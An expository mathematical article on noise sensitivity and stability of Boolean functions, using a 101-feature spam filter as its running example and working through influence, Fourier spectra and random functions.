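# Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions, and what it says about classifiers under random input noise

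## What does it mean for a Boolean function to be sensitive to noise?

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one of two values. Logic circuits compute Boolean functions, and two-candidate voting rules are Boolean functions, as are classifiers that use yes-or-no features to sort inputs into two classes. Suppose a small random share of the input bits flips. A function is noise stable if its output nearly always stays the same, and noise sensitive if its new output is close to a fresh coin toss, even when only 1% of the bits flip. A function picked at random from all Boolean functions on many bits is almost certainly noise sensitive, which Garban and Steif (2011) leave as an exercise in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*.

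Our running example is a spam filter that reads 101 yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it contains a link or whether the sender is new, and answers "spam" or "not spam". Before the features reach the filter, a fault garbles each one with a chance of 1 in 100. How often does the answer change?

### Random inputs and random flips

Here each bit is either −1 or 1. The set of all n-bit strings, {−1,1}^n, is called the hypercube. Its 2^n corners are the strings, and an edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one bit, so for n = 3 it is an ordinary cube. A Boolean function f from {−1,1}^n to {−1,1} splits the corners into two classes.

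The input x is uniform on the hypercube, so each bit is an independent fair coin toss. Flipping each bit of x independently with probability ε, the noise rate, gives a second string x'. The two strings are identical at ε = 0 and independent at ε = 1/2. Above 1/2 they become dependent again, and at ε = 1 every bit flips, so x' determines x. We therefore restrict ε to at most 1/2. The noisy string x' is also uniform, and (x, x') has the same distribution as (x', x), so you can't tell from the pair which string is the original.

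Uniform inputs are an idealisation, since the features of real messages are not equally likely to be 0 or 1. Garban and Steif also treat bits that equal 1 with some other probability p. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, note that their own results carry over to that case as long as p does not depend on n.

Papers define the noise rate ε in two ways, which causes a lot of confusion. Benjamini and colleagues flip each bit with probability ε, as above. Garban and Steif re-randomise each bit with probability ε, replacing it with the result of a fair coin toss. The toss restores the old value half the time, so their ε flips a bit with probability ε/2, and a noise rate of 0.02 in their notes is a noise rate of 0.01 here. Both conventions pick out the same functions as sensitive, but Garban and Steif's formulas have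 1 − ε where those below have 1 − 2ε. From here on, ε always means the chance of a flip.

### Three functions of 101 bits

The flip probability of f at noise rate ε is the chance that f(x) and f(x') differ. It is easy to calculate for three standard functions, and the values differ widely. With n = 101 and ε = 0.01, noise flips about one bit on average and flips none 36% of the time.

The simplest function is the dictator, f(x) = x₁, which copies one bit to the output and ignores the rest. Its output changes exactly when noise flips that bit, so its flip probability is ε, here 1%, however many other bits there are.

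Parity multiplies all the bits together, so its output depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Each flipped bit reverses the output, so noise changes the output exactly when it flips an odd number of bits. The probability of this follows from the average of f(x)f(x'), which is the product of xᵢxᵢ' over all i. Each factor is 1 with probability 1 − ε and −1 with probability ε, so its average is 1 − 2ε, and by independence the average of the whole product is (1 − 2ε)^n. This average equals the probability that f(x) and f(x') agree minus the probability that they disagree, so the probability that the output flips is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^n)/2. For ε = 0.01, that is 43.5% at 101 bits (43.4% at 100).

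Majority returns the sign of the sum of the bits, with n odd to rule out ties. Its flip probability has no equally simple formula at finite n, but Minzer (2021), in the MIT lecture notes *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, derives the limit for large n geometrically. By the central limit theorem, the sums of the bits of x and x', each divided by √n, behave for large n like a pair of standard Gaussians with correlation 1 − 2ε. Such a pair can be produced by projecting one standard Gaussian vector in the plane onto two directions separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = 1 − 2ε. The two signs differ when the vector lands in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so this happens with probability 2θ/2π, and the flip probability tends to arccos(1 − 2ε)/π. At ε = 0.01, the angle is about 11.5 degrees and the limit is 6.4%. *Noise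 stability of functions with low influences* gives the same limit in another form, with the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement tending to (2/π) arcsin(1 − 2ε).

With only 101 bits, the exact figure is lower, at 5.4%. One flip changes the majority only if the other 100 bits are tied, which has probability 8.0%. Two flips also give 8.0%, since they cancel unless both push the same way, and three or four flips each give 12%. Weighting these by the chance of each number of flips, including the 36% chance of none, gives 5.4%. The Gaussian formula doesn't account for how often noise leaves a short string unchanged.

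| Function | Flip probability | n = 101, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, n growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit copied to the output | ε | 1% | 1% |
| Majority | tends to arccos(1 − 2ε)/π | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Parity | (1 − (1 − 2ε)^n)/2 | 43.5% | 50% |

The copying function is hard to disturb because noise rarely flips the one bit it depends on. Majority depends on every bit, but each has little influence. The sum of 101 random ±1 bits is typically about 10 away from zero, and one flip moves it by 2, so a flip can change the output only when the vote was nearly tied. Adding more bits changes little, because the typical margin and the typical change due to noise, about 2√(εn), both grow like √n. The probability that the output flips therefore settles at roughly (2/π)√ε. For small ε, this is much larger than ε, and halving it requires cutting the noise to a quarter. Parity has no margin, since flipping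 any one bit changes the output. Once several flips are likely, their number is almost equally likely to be odd or even, so the output changes with probability close to 1/2.

Elections are the usual example. Boston University lecture notes describe a vote in which each ballot has a small chance of being misrecorded, and Minzer attributes the errors to a bad communication channel. Steven Heilman notes that random corruption of votes is more than four times as likely to change the result under the US Electoral College as under a plain majority. The model assumes that voters toss fair coins, which makes every election close. In a large electorate with a steady 60% for one candidate, a 1% error rate would almost never change a majority result. The same caution applies to the spam filter, because a flip probability under uniform inputs is an average over all 2^101 possible messages, most of which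 nobody will ever send.

### Sensitive and stable sequences

A flip probability of 50% is what one would see if x' had nothing to do with x, at least for a balanced function, one that returns each value on half of the inputs. A function that nearly always returns 1 has a low flip probability whatever the noise does. Covariance corrects for this. The covariance of f(x) and f(x') is the average of f(x)f(x') minus the square of the average of f(x), and it is zero when the two outputs are independent. Because the outputs are ±1, the average of f(x)f(x') equals one minus twice the flip probability, and a line of algebra gives

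flip probability = (Var f − Cov(f(x), f(x')))/2.

If x and x' are independent, the flip probability is Var f/2, as Minzer notes. No noise rate ε up to 1/2 can push it higher, because the covariance of f(x) and f(x') is never negative. To see why, let z be a uniform string, and let x and x' be separate noisy copies of z at rate δ, where (1 − 2δ)² = 1 − 2ε. Then (x, x') has the same distribution as a uniform input and its noisy copy at rate ε. Given z, f(x) and f(x') are independent and have the same mean g(z). The average of f(x)f(x') is therefore the average of g(z)², so the covariance is the variance of g(z), which cannot be negative.

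The definitions apply to a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, where fₙ takes n bits as input. The sequence may skip some values of n, as it must for majority.

The sequence is noise sensitive if, for every fixed ε above 0, the covariance of fₙ(x) and fₙ(x') tends to 0 as n grows.

A sequence of Boolean functions fₙ is noise stable if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a noise rate ε > 0 at which noise changes the output of each fₙ with probability at most δ.

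Sensitivity concerns a fixed noise rate as n goes to infinity, while stability concerns a shrinking noise rate and requires a single bound that holds for every n. Copying one input bit is stable because the output flips with probability ε for every n. Majority is also stable, as Benjamini and colleagues prove. Parity is sensitive because (1 − 2ε)^n goes to zero for any fixed ε above 0. Benjamini and colleagues originally used an equivalent definition, in which an event is sensitive if, for all but a small share of inputs, knowing the input barely improves one's prediction of the output after noise. The hidden-string argument connects the two definitions, because g(z) is that prediction and the covariance measures how much it varies. They also show that checking a single noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2 is enough to establish sensitivity.

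Noise sensitivity is defined for sequences of functions because the distinction between sensitive and stable appears only as n grows. The flip probability of a fixed function on n bits is at most nε, which goes to zero with ε, so every fixed function would count as stable. Unless the function is constant, its covariance is also strictly positive at every ε below 1/2, so no nonconstant function would count as sensitive. Parity on 3 bits has a flip probability of 2.9% at ε = 0.01 and would make a serviceable classifier in light noise, but parity on 1,001 bits would be useless. For a particular classifier, Minzer gives a finite version of the definition, in which f is (ε, ξ) noise sensitive if its flip probability at rate ε lies within ξ of Var f/2. Parity on 101 bits is (0.01, 0.065) noise sensitive. Minzer, like many computer scientists, also uses "noise sensitivity" for the flip probability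 itself, so a function can have a noise sensitivity without being noise sensitive.

Sensitive and stable are opposite extremes, and many sequences of functions are neither. A simple example uses parity for odd n and copies the first bit for even n. A more instructive example mixes the two rules within each function. Let the output be x₁ when x₂ = 1, and the product of the remaining bits, x₃ to xₙ, when x₂ = −1. Half the inputs then follow a rule that noise barely affects, and half follow a rule that noise scrambles. As n grows, the covariance approaches (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)/2 rather than zero, so the sequence is not sensitive. It is also not stable, because the flip probability approaches at least 1/4 however small the noise is. Garban (2010), in *Oded Schramm's contributions to noise sensitivity*, describes the general situation as a sum of a stable part, which persists under noise, and a sensitive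 part, which does not.

A sequence of functions can be both noise sensitive and noise stable only if its variance tends to zero. If it is sensitive, the flip probability approaches Var fₙ/2 at every noise rate, and if it is stable, that probability stays near zero at low rates, so the variance must vanish. Conversely, any sequence whose variance vanishes meets both conditions. For example, the function that returns 1 only when all n bits are 1, like a spam filter that flags one message out of 2^n, is formally noise sensitive, but only because it is almost constant.

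A function's sensitivity to noise can depend on whether the bits flip independently. Benjamini and colleagues also consider noise that flips exactly q randomly chosen bits. Parity is the most sensitive function under independent flips, but it is perfectly predictable under this noise when q is known, because an even q never changes it and an odd q always does.

### Influence

Flip probability averages over many simultaneous flips, so it helps to know what a single flip does. Bit i is pivotal for f at the input x if flipping that bit alone changes f(x). For majority on three bits at the input (1, 1, −1), the first two bits are pivotal and the third is not. The influence of bit i, Iᵢ(f), is the probability that bit i is pivotal at a uniformly random input. The total influence I(f) is the sum of the influences of all bits, which equals the average number of pivotal bits. Garban and Steif, in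 their book *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Percolation*, trace the idea of influence to political science, where it is called the Banzhaf index and measures a voter's power, and further back to work by L. Penrose in 1946.

Total influence I(f) equals the number of hypercube edges whose two ends lie in different classes, divided by 2^(n−1). For majority on three bits, 6 of the cube's 12 edges join opposite classes, so I(f) = 6/4 = 1.5, which matches the sum of three influences of 1/2 each. For a classifier, total influence is the size of the decision boundary, measured in single-bit changes.

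Total influence limits the damage that noise can do:

flip probability ≤ ε × I(f).

The proof applies the noise one bit at a time, from bit 1 to bit n. If f(x) and f(x') differ, the output changed at some step. It changes at step i exactly when noise flips bit i, which has probability ε, and bit i is pivotal for the string just before that step. That string is still uniform and is independent of whether bit i is about to flip, so step i changes the output with probability ε × Iᵢ(f). Adding up the steps gives the bound. When ε = 1/2, x' is independent of x and the bound becomes Var f ≤ I(f), the discrete Poincaré inequality, which Garban and Steif suggest proving by the same kind of interpolation.

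For the function that copies a bit, the total influence is 1 and the bound is exact. For majority on 101 bits, each influence is 8.0%, the probability that the other 100 bits tie, so the total influence is about 8.0. At ε = 0.01 the bound is then 8.0%, while the true flip probability is 5.4%. For parity on 101 bits, flipping any one bit always changes the output, so the total influence is 101 and the bound at ε = 0.01 is 101%, which is uninformative. The bound becomes accurate for parity when flips are so rare that two hardly ever occur together. At ε = 0.0001 it is 1.01%, and the true value is 1.0%.

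A sequence whose total influence stays bounded as n grows is therefore noise stable. The converse fails because majority is noise stable even though its total influence grows like √(2n/π), so large total influence does not by itself make a function noise sensitive. At 10,001 bits, majority's total influence is about 80, so the bound at ε = 0.01 is about 80%, while the true flip probability is about 6.4%. The bound is loose because the step-by-step argument counts every change of output along the way, and a near-tied majority can change back and forth several times.

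### Where the notion came from

Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm introduced noise sensitivity in the paper mentioned earlier, usually dated 1999. Their first three examples are the dictator, majority, and a crossing in percolation, a model from statistical physics. The third uses a rectangular grid with m + 1 points along one side and m along the other, where a fair coin toss decides whether each edge is open or closed. The Boolean function indicates whether a path of open edges joins the left side to the right, which happens with probability exactly 1/2. Benjamini and colleagues proved that this function is noise sensitive using a general criterion based on influences. Garban illustrates the effect on a grid 90 steps wide by re-tossing the coins for a tenth of the edges. Most of the fine detail survives, but the largest connected clusters look quite different.

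*Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) contrasts voting schemes, which should give the same result for nearly identical ballots, with percolation, which is highly sensitive to tiny changes. The 1999 paper focused on this sensitivity. The aim was to use it to compare crossing probabilities on different grids, and so show that they approach a limit as the mesh gets finer, though the paper acknowledged that such applications were still out of reach. It also noted that the stability of majority and the dictator is atypical.

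## Which part of a function does noise destroy?

Noise can scramble one part of a function and spare the rest. One example is the function that equals x₁ when x₂ = 1 and the product of x₃ to xₙ when x₂ = −1. Noise mostly preserves its answers in the first case, which covers half the inputs, and scrambles them in the second. Most functions don't divide so clearly, but every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. Noise shrinks each parity by a factor that depends only on how many bits it multiplies.

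### Writing majority as a sum of parities

Majority on three bits equals a polynomial:

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2.

At (1, 1, 1) the right-hand side is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and at (1, 1, −1) it is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Flipping all three bits changes the sign of both sides, and reordering the bits changes neither side, so these two checks cover all eight inputs.

O'Donnell (2021) shows how to build such a polynomial for any function f on the hypercube. For each corner a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over all n bits equals 1 at a and 0 at every other corner. Multiply each of these products by f(a), add them up, and the result agrees with f everywhere. Expanding the brackets leaves a sum of products of distinct bits. Each product is the parity of some set S of bits. Write χ_S for that parity, with χ_S = 1 when S is empty, and f̂(S) for its coefficient, so that

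f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all sets S of bits.

The number of bits in S is the degree of the term.

A quicker way to find the coefficient f̂(S) is to multiply f by χ_S and average over all inputs. This works because different parities are uncorrelated. The product of χ_S and χ_T is the parity of the bits that lie in exactly one of the two sets, and under a uniform input any parity of one or more bits averages to zero, so only f̂(S) remains. For a Boolean function, this average is the probability that f and χ_S agree minus the probability that they disagree. Majority on three bits agrees with x₁ on 6 of the 8 inputs, so the coefficient of x₁ is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on 2 inputs, which gives −1/2, and with x₁x₂ on 4, which gives 0.

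Squaring f and averaging also removes the cross terms, which leaves the sum of the squared coefficients (Parseval's theorem). For a Boolean function this sum is 1, since f² = 1. The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f, so the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance. The Fourier weight at degree k, or W_k, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets of k bits. Majority on three bits has weight 3/4 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3.

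### What noise does to one parity

The calculation for parity on all n bits also works for parity on any set S of bits. Given x, each noisy bit xᵢ' is (1 − 2ε)xᵢ on average, so the average of χ_S(x') is (1 − 2ε)^|S| χ_S(x).

If we re-toss each bit with probability 2ε, this factor is the probability that we re-toss no bit of S.

The noise operator T turns f into the function Tf whose value at x is the average of f(x') over the noise. Averaging a sum means averaging each term, so

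Tf(x) = Σ (1 − 2ε)^|S| f̂(S) χ_S(x).

The values of Tf lie between −1 and 1 and show how confidently x predicts the output after noise. A classifier smoothed by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input outputs the sign of Tf. For three-bit majority at ε = 0.01, noise multiplies the degree-1 terms by 0.98 and the degree-3 term by about 0.941. Tf is then 0.9994 after a unanimous vote and 0.961 after a two-to-one vote, so noise changes the result 0.03% of the time in the first case and 2.0% in the second.

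### The covariance, degree by degree

For a given x, the noisy output f(x') averages to Tf(x), so the average of f(x)f(x') equals the average of f(x)Tf(x). Expanding both factors and dropping the cross terms leaves the sum of (1 − 2ε)^|S| f̂(S)². The empty set contributes the square of the average of f. Subtracting it gives the covariance:

Cov(f(x), f(x')) = Σ (1 − 2ε)^|S| f̂(S)², summed over nonempty S.

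Grouping the sets by size turns this into the sum of (1 − 2ε)^k W_k over the degrees k from 1 to n. The flip probability is half the variance minus half the covariance, or

flip probability = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2ε)^k) W_k.

For three-bit majority at ε = 0.01, the covariance is 0.735 + 0.235 = 0.970 and the flip probability is 1.5%.

The factor (1 − 2ε)^k is the share of a degree-k term that survives:

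| Degree | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 32.8% |
| 50 | 90.5% | 36.4% | 0.001% |
| 200 | 67.0% | 1.8% | practically 0 |

For small ε the factor is close to e^(−2εk), so noise barely shrinks terms whose degree is well below 1/(2ε) and nearly eliminates terms whose degree is well above it. At a noise rate of 1%, the crossover is around degree 50, whether the function reads 101 bits or a million. Input length matters only because longer inputs allow terms of higher degree.

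### Dictator, majority and parity

At ε = 0.01, noise leaves 98% of the weight of the dictator x₁, which is a single term of degree 1. It leaves 13% of the weight of parity on 101 bits, a single term of degree 101, so parity's output flips with probability 43.5%.

Majority lies in between, though much closer to the dictator. All of its even-degree coefficients are zero, because reversing every bit reverses the majority but doesn't change the parity of an even number of bits. The coefficient of a single bit equals that bit's influence, because the bit's two values cancel in the average when it is not pivotal, and the output equals the bit when it is. On 101 bits, each influence is about 0.0796, so the weight at degree 1 is about 101 × 0.0796², or 64%.

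For majority, the average of f(x)f(x') tends to 2/π × arcsin(1 − 2ε) as n grows, and this limit determines the whole limiting spectrum. By the covariance formula, the limit is a power series in 1 − 2ε whose coefficients are the limiting weights, so comparing it with the arcsine series gives those weights. Garban and Steif set this comparison as a problem and credit Bernasconi with computing the coefficients explicitly. The weight is 63.7% at degree 1, 10.6% at degree 3, 4.8% at degree 5 and 2.8% at degree 7. It then falls off slowly, with roughly 0.5/√k lying beyond degree k. This long tail is why majority's flip probability shrinks only like √ε. When the noise is four times weaker, the crossover degree is four times higher, but the weight beyond it only halves.

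O'Donnell also concludes from the formula that dictators and their negations are the most stable balanced functions. A balanced function has no weight at degree 0, so noise multiplies each unit of its weight by at most 1 − 2ε, and its flip probability is at least ε. Equality requires all the weight to be at degree 1, so f must be a sum of terms aᵢxᵢ. Flipping bit i then changes f by 2|aᵢ|, and since f takes only the values 1 and −1, each aᵢ must be 0, 1 or −1. The squares of the aᵢ add up to 1, so exactly one of them is nonzero, and f is a dictator or its negation. For the spam filter, this means that no rule that flags exactly half of all messages can have a lower error rate under noise than a single feature.

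### What the formula implies about sensitivity

For ε up to 1/2, every term in the covariance formula is at least zero, so the covariance is never negative. Above 1/2, the nonzero terms of odd degree are negative.

Every factor (1 − 2ε)^k also falls as ε rises towards 1/2, so more noise means less covariance and a higher flip probability. The total influence I(f) determines how fast the flip probability starts to rise. Flipping bit i reverses exactly the parities that contain it, and from this Garban and Steif derive that the influence of bit i is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S that contain i. Summing over all bits counts each set once for every bit in it, so the total influence is Σ k W_k, the average degree of the function. This is also the slope of the flip probability at ε = 0, so the bound ε × I(f) is accurate for very light noise. At higher rates, the bound still includes εk times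 the weight at each degree k, although no degree can add more than half its weight to the flip probability.

The covariance at one noise rate also controls the covariance at every other. Suppose that for a sequence fₙ the covariance tends to 0 at a single rate ε₀ strictly between 0 and 1/2. No term in the sum is negative, so (1 − 2ε₀)^k W_k is at most the covariance, and for each fixed k the weight W_k must tend to 0. Now take any other rate ε between 0 and 1/2, and a cut-off degree K. The terms up to K add at most W₁ + … + W_K to the covariance at rate ε. The terms above K add at most (1 − 2ε)^K, because the weights total at most 1. Choose K large enough to make (1 − 2ε)^K small, then let n grow until the weights up to K are small too. Zadik (2014), in *Noise sensitivity*, writes out this argument, which proves two things together: sensitivity at one rate implies sensitivity at all rates,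 and

a sequence is noise sensitive exactly when W_k(fₙ) tends to 0 for every fixed degree k ≥ 1.

Benjamini and colleagues proved this criterion in their original paper by working with the variance of Tf(x), the best prediction of f(x') from x.

Both results concern limits, and a particular function can behave very differently at two noise rates. Parity on 31 bits changes its output 49.95% of the time at ε = 0.1, practically a coin toss, but only 23% of the time at ε = 0.01. Jensen's inequality shows that this is the worst case. The covariance at a lower rate ε is at most the covariance at ε₀ raised to the power ln(1 − 2ε)/ln(1 − 2ε₀). From 10% noise to 1%, that power is 0.09, so a covariance of 0.001 at the higher rate guarantees only that the covariance at the lower rate is below 0.54.

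A sensitive sequence can also hide its sensitivity at every practical size. Take the parity of only the first log₂ n bits, rounded up. The degree of this function grows without limit, so the sequence is noise sensitive. At ε = 0.01, however, its flip probability is 6.6% for 101 bits and 17% for a million. It does not reach 49% until n is about 2^194. What matters for a real classifier is how its degrees compare with 1/(2ε), and a proof that the low-degree weights vanish in the limit does not give that comparison unless it comes with rates. (A function chosen at random has most of its weight near degree n/2, so it has no such slow start.)

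### What the formula implies about stability

A sequence of Boolean functions is noise stable exactly when, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a degree k, independent of n, such that every function in the sequence has Fourier weight at most δ at degree k and above.

If the functions are stable, their weight at high degrees must be small. For any δ > 0, stability gives an ε > 0 for which the flip probability is at most δ/4 for every n, and a large enough k makes (1 − 2ε)^k at most 1/2. Each unit of weight at degree k or above then adds at least 1/4 to the flip probability, so the total weight there is at most δ. Conversely, the flip probability is at most kε plus half the weight at degree k or above. If some k makes that weight small for all n, then a small enough ε makes kε small too, so the functions are stable.

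The first half of this proof also works on a single function, where it uses a measured flip probability to bound the weight at high degrees. At ε = 0.01 the factor (1 − 2ε)^k falls below 1/2 at degree 35. Majority on 101 bits has a flip probability of 5.4%, so at most 22% of its weight can lie at degree 35 or above. The true share for large n is about 9%, so the bound is loose, but it requires only the flip probability. Learning theorists call this high-degree weight the Fourier tail. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers it together with noise sensitivity in a chapter on learning under assumptions about the input distribution.

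The rule with two halves now comes apart cleanly. Its expansion has four terms:

f(x) = x₁/2 + x₁x₂/2 + x₃x₄⋯xₙ/2 − x₂x₃⋯xₙ/2.

Each term has weight 1/4, and the degrees are 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1. Half the weight stays at degrees 1 and 2 for every n, so the sequence is not noise sensitive. The other half is at degrees that grow with n, so the sequence is not noise stable either. For light noise and large n, Tf is close to x₁(1 + x₂)/2. This equals x₁ when x₂ = 1. When x₂ = −1 it is 0, which gives no prediction.

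## Why is a Boolean function chosen at random noise sensitive?

We can choose a Boolean function on n bits at random by tossing a fair coin for each of the 2^n input strings and recording the result as the output at that string. The tosses can come out in 2^(2^n) equally likely ways, one for each Boolean function, so each function is equally likely to be chosen. On 3 bits there are 256 functions. A random spam filter on 101 features is a table of about 2.5 × 10^30 coin tosses, which is too long for any computer to store.

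In Problem I.14 of their lecture notes, Garban and Steif ask whether a "generic" Boolean function would be stable or sensitive, then ask the reader to show that a randomly chosen sequence f₁, f₂, f₃, … is almost surely (with probability 1) noise sensitive. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, cite the result as Exercise 1.14 of Garban and Steif's book. The exercise is straightforward, while the subject's harder theorems concern particular functions, such as percolation crossings, where the outputs at neighbouring inputs depend on one another. Benjamini and colleagues mention the random function only in a parenthesis, alongside parity, as an example of why one of their theorems needs monotone functions, whose output never goes from 1 to −1 when an input bit goes from −1 to 1.

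### Proof from the chance that no bit flips

If x and y are different strings, f(x) and f(y) come from separate coin tosses, so their product is 1 or −1 with equal probability and averages to zero over the choice of f. If x and y are the same, the product is always 1. So for an input x and its noisy copy x', the average of f(x)f(x') over the choice of f is 1 when noise flips no bit and 0 otherwise.

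E[f(x)f(x')] is the average of f(x)f(x') over inputs and noise with f held fixed. We can average in either order, so the average of E[f(x)f(x')] over all functions is the probability that no bit flips, (1 − ε)^n.

The covariance also subtracts the square of the mean of f. That mean is an average of 2^n independent coin tosses, and its square is 2^(−n) on average. Hence

average covariance = (1 − ε)^n − 2^(−n).

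At ε = 1/2 this is zero, as it should be, because x' is then independent of x.

The flip probability is half of 1 − E[f(x)f(x')], so its average over functions is (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/2. With probability (1 − ε)^n the noise changes no bits, so the output stays the same. Otherwise the output at x' is a separate coin toss, which differs from the output at x half the time. At n = 100 the average flip probability is 31.7% for ε = 0.01 and 49.7% for ε = 0.05. For random functions of the spam filter's 101 features, it is 31.9% at 1% noise.

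For ε up to 1/2 the covariance is never negative, so a small average can't come from large positive and negative values that cancel. By Markov's inequality, the share of functions with covariance δ or more is then at most the average covariance divided by δ, and so at most (1 − ε)^n/δ. On 1,000 bits with 1% noise, the average covariance is about 0.00004, so at most 0.43% of functions have a covariance of 0.01 or more.

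The last step uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma to extend the result from single values of n to the whole sequence. The lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. Here the nth event is that fₙ has covariance δ or more. Its probability is at most (1 − ε)^n/δ, and these bounds form a geometric series with the finite sum (1 − ε)/(εδ), so with probability 1 the covariance of fₙ stays below δ from some n onwards. With probability 1 this holds for δ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on simultaneously, because countably many events of probability 1 also have probability 1 together. The covariance therefore tends to 0 at noise rate ε with probability 1. Sensitivity at one rate implies sensitivity at every rate, so the sequence is noise sensitive with probability 1.

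The Borel–Cantelli lemma doesn't require the events to be independent, so the conclusion holds however the draws for different n are related, even if each fₙ reuses part of the table for fₙ₋₁.

### The same result from the spectrum

In a later exercise, Garban and Steif ask what the spectrum of a generic Boolean function looks like. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all 2^n inputs. For a random function, each f(x) is a fair ±1 coin toss, and multiplying it by the fixed sign χ_S(x) gives another fair toss. Every coefficient is therefore an average of 2^n independent tosses, with mean 0 and mean square 2^(−n). Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the same fact in *Trapped by Simplicity* and add that different coefficients are uncorrelated. The coefficients are not independent, because their squares must add up to 1.

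All 2^n sets of bits therefore receive the same share of the weight on average, and the weight at degree k depends only on how many sets of k bits there are:

average of W_k = C(n, k)/2^n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. This is also the probability of k heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Most sets of bits have about n/2 members, so most of the weight lies near degree n/2, within a few multiples of √n/2. On 101 bits, about 95% of it lies between degrees 41 and 60. On 20 bits, degree 10 has 17.6% of the weight on average and degree 1 has 0.002%.

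For a fixed degree k, the average weight is C(n, k)/2^n. Since C(n, k) grows only like a power of n, the sum of these averages over n is finite, so Markov's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma give W_k(fₙ) → 0 with probability 1. By the spectral criterion, the sequence is noise sensitive. The covariance formula also gives the rate from the first proof. Noise multiplies the weight at degree k by (1 − 2ε)^k, and by the binomial theorem the sum of (1 − 2ε)^k C(n, k)/2^n over all k is ((1 + 1 − 2ε)/2)^n = (1 − ε)^n. Removing the k = 0 term gives an average covariance of (1 − ε)^n − 2^(−n).

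No single parity has a large coefficient either. *Nonlinearity Measures of Random Boolean Functions* (2013) proves a limit for the number of outputs one must change to turn a random function into a parity or its negation. This limit implies that the function's largest coefficient is about √(2n ln 2/2^n) in size. On 20 bits that is 0.005, so the best-matching parity, or its negation, agrees with a typical function on about 50.3% of inputs.

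The low-degree coefficients also do little to identify a random function. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, compares the number of functions with the number of possible lists of coefficients. Each coefficient is a sum of 2^n signs divided by 2^n, so it can take at most 2^n + 1 values. If there are K sets of at most d bits, the coefficients up to degree d can take at most (2^n + 1)^K combinations of values. This is far fewer than the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions when K is below roughly 2^n/n, so nearly every function shares all those coefficients with another function. For n = 101, this argument works up to degree 38.

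Chen proves that the threshold for d lies within order √(n ln n) of n/2. Above it, the coefficients up to degree d determine nearly every function f, because that part of the expansion is close enough to f that its sign equals f at every input. For threshold functions, which are the signs of weighted sums of bits, Chow showed in 1961 that the coefficients of degree 0 and 1 are enough.

### How much one random function differs from another

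The flip probabilities of random functions lie far closer together than Markov's inequality suggests. The variance of E[f(x)f(x')] over functions measures how close they are.

For a fixed f, E[f(x)f(x')] is a sum over all pairs of strings (x, y), in which f(x)f(y) has the weight 2^(−n) ε^d (1 − ε)^(n−d), with d the number of bits in which x and y differ. The pairs with x = y contribute exactly (1 − ε)^n whatever f is. The remaining pairs come in twos, since (x, y) and (y, x) give the same product, so each unordered pair has twice the weight. The products f(x)f(y) for different unordered pairs have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Each string x has C(n, d) strings y at distance d, so the sum of ε^(2d)(1 − ε)^(2(n−d)) over the strings y other than x is ((1 − ε)² + ε²)^n − (1 − ε)^(2n), again by the binomial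 theorem. Collecting the factors gives

variance = 2 · 2^(−n) [((1 − ε)² + ε²)^n − (1 − ε)^(2n)].

For n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the average flip probability is (1 − 0.9^20)/2 = 43.9%. In the variance formula, 0.82^20 is 0.0189 and 0.9^40 is 0.0148, so the bracket is 0.0041. Multiplying by 2/2^20 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.000089 for E[f(x)f(x')]. The standard deviation of the flip probability is half that, about 0.004 percentage points, so two random functions on 20 bits typically have flip probabilities within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other. For the 101-bit spam filter at 1% noise, the standard deviation of the flip probability is about 2 × 10^(−17).

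Large deviations are even rarer. The outputs of f are independent, and changing one of them changes E[f(x)f(x')] by at most 4/2^n. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality therefore implies that the share of functions whose flip probability is more than η away from the average is at most 2 exp(−2^n η²/2). *Distribution of the absolute indicator of random Boolean functions* (Caullery and Rodier, 2018) applies the same inequality to a related quantity. On 20 bits, fewer than 4 functions in 10^23 are more than one percentage point from the average, at any noise rate. Majority and the dictators are among these exceptions.

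The variance also gives a sharper form of the theorem. For a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, the standard deviation of the covariance shrinks faster than its average, (1 − ε)^n. Chebyshev's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma then show that, with probability 1, the covariance of fₙ divided by (1 − ε)^n tends to 1.

Jonasson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise sensitivity for random functions, which differ in what the probabilities average over. Quenched sensitivity means that, with high probability over the draw of f, the covariance of f(x) and f(x') is small once f is fixed. Annealed sensitivity means that the covariance of f(x) and f(x') is small when the function, the input and the noise are all random. Jonasson and colleagues prove that annealed sensitivity holds exactly when both quenched sensitivity holds and the variance, over functions, of the mean output tends to 0.

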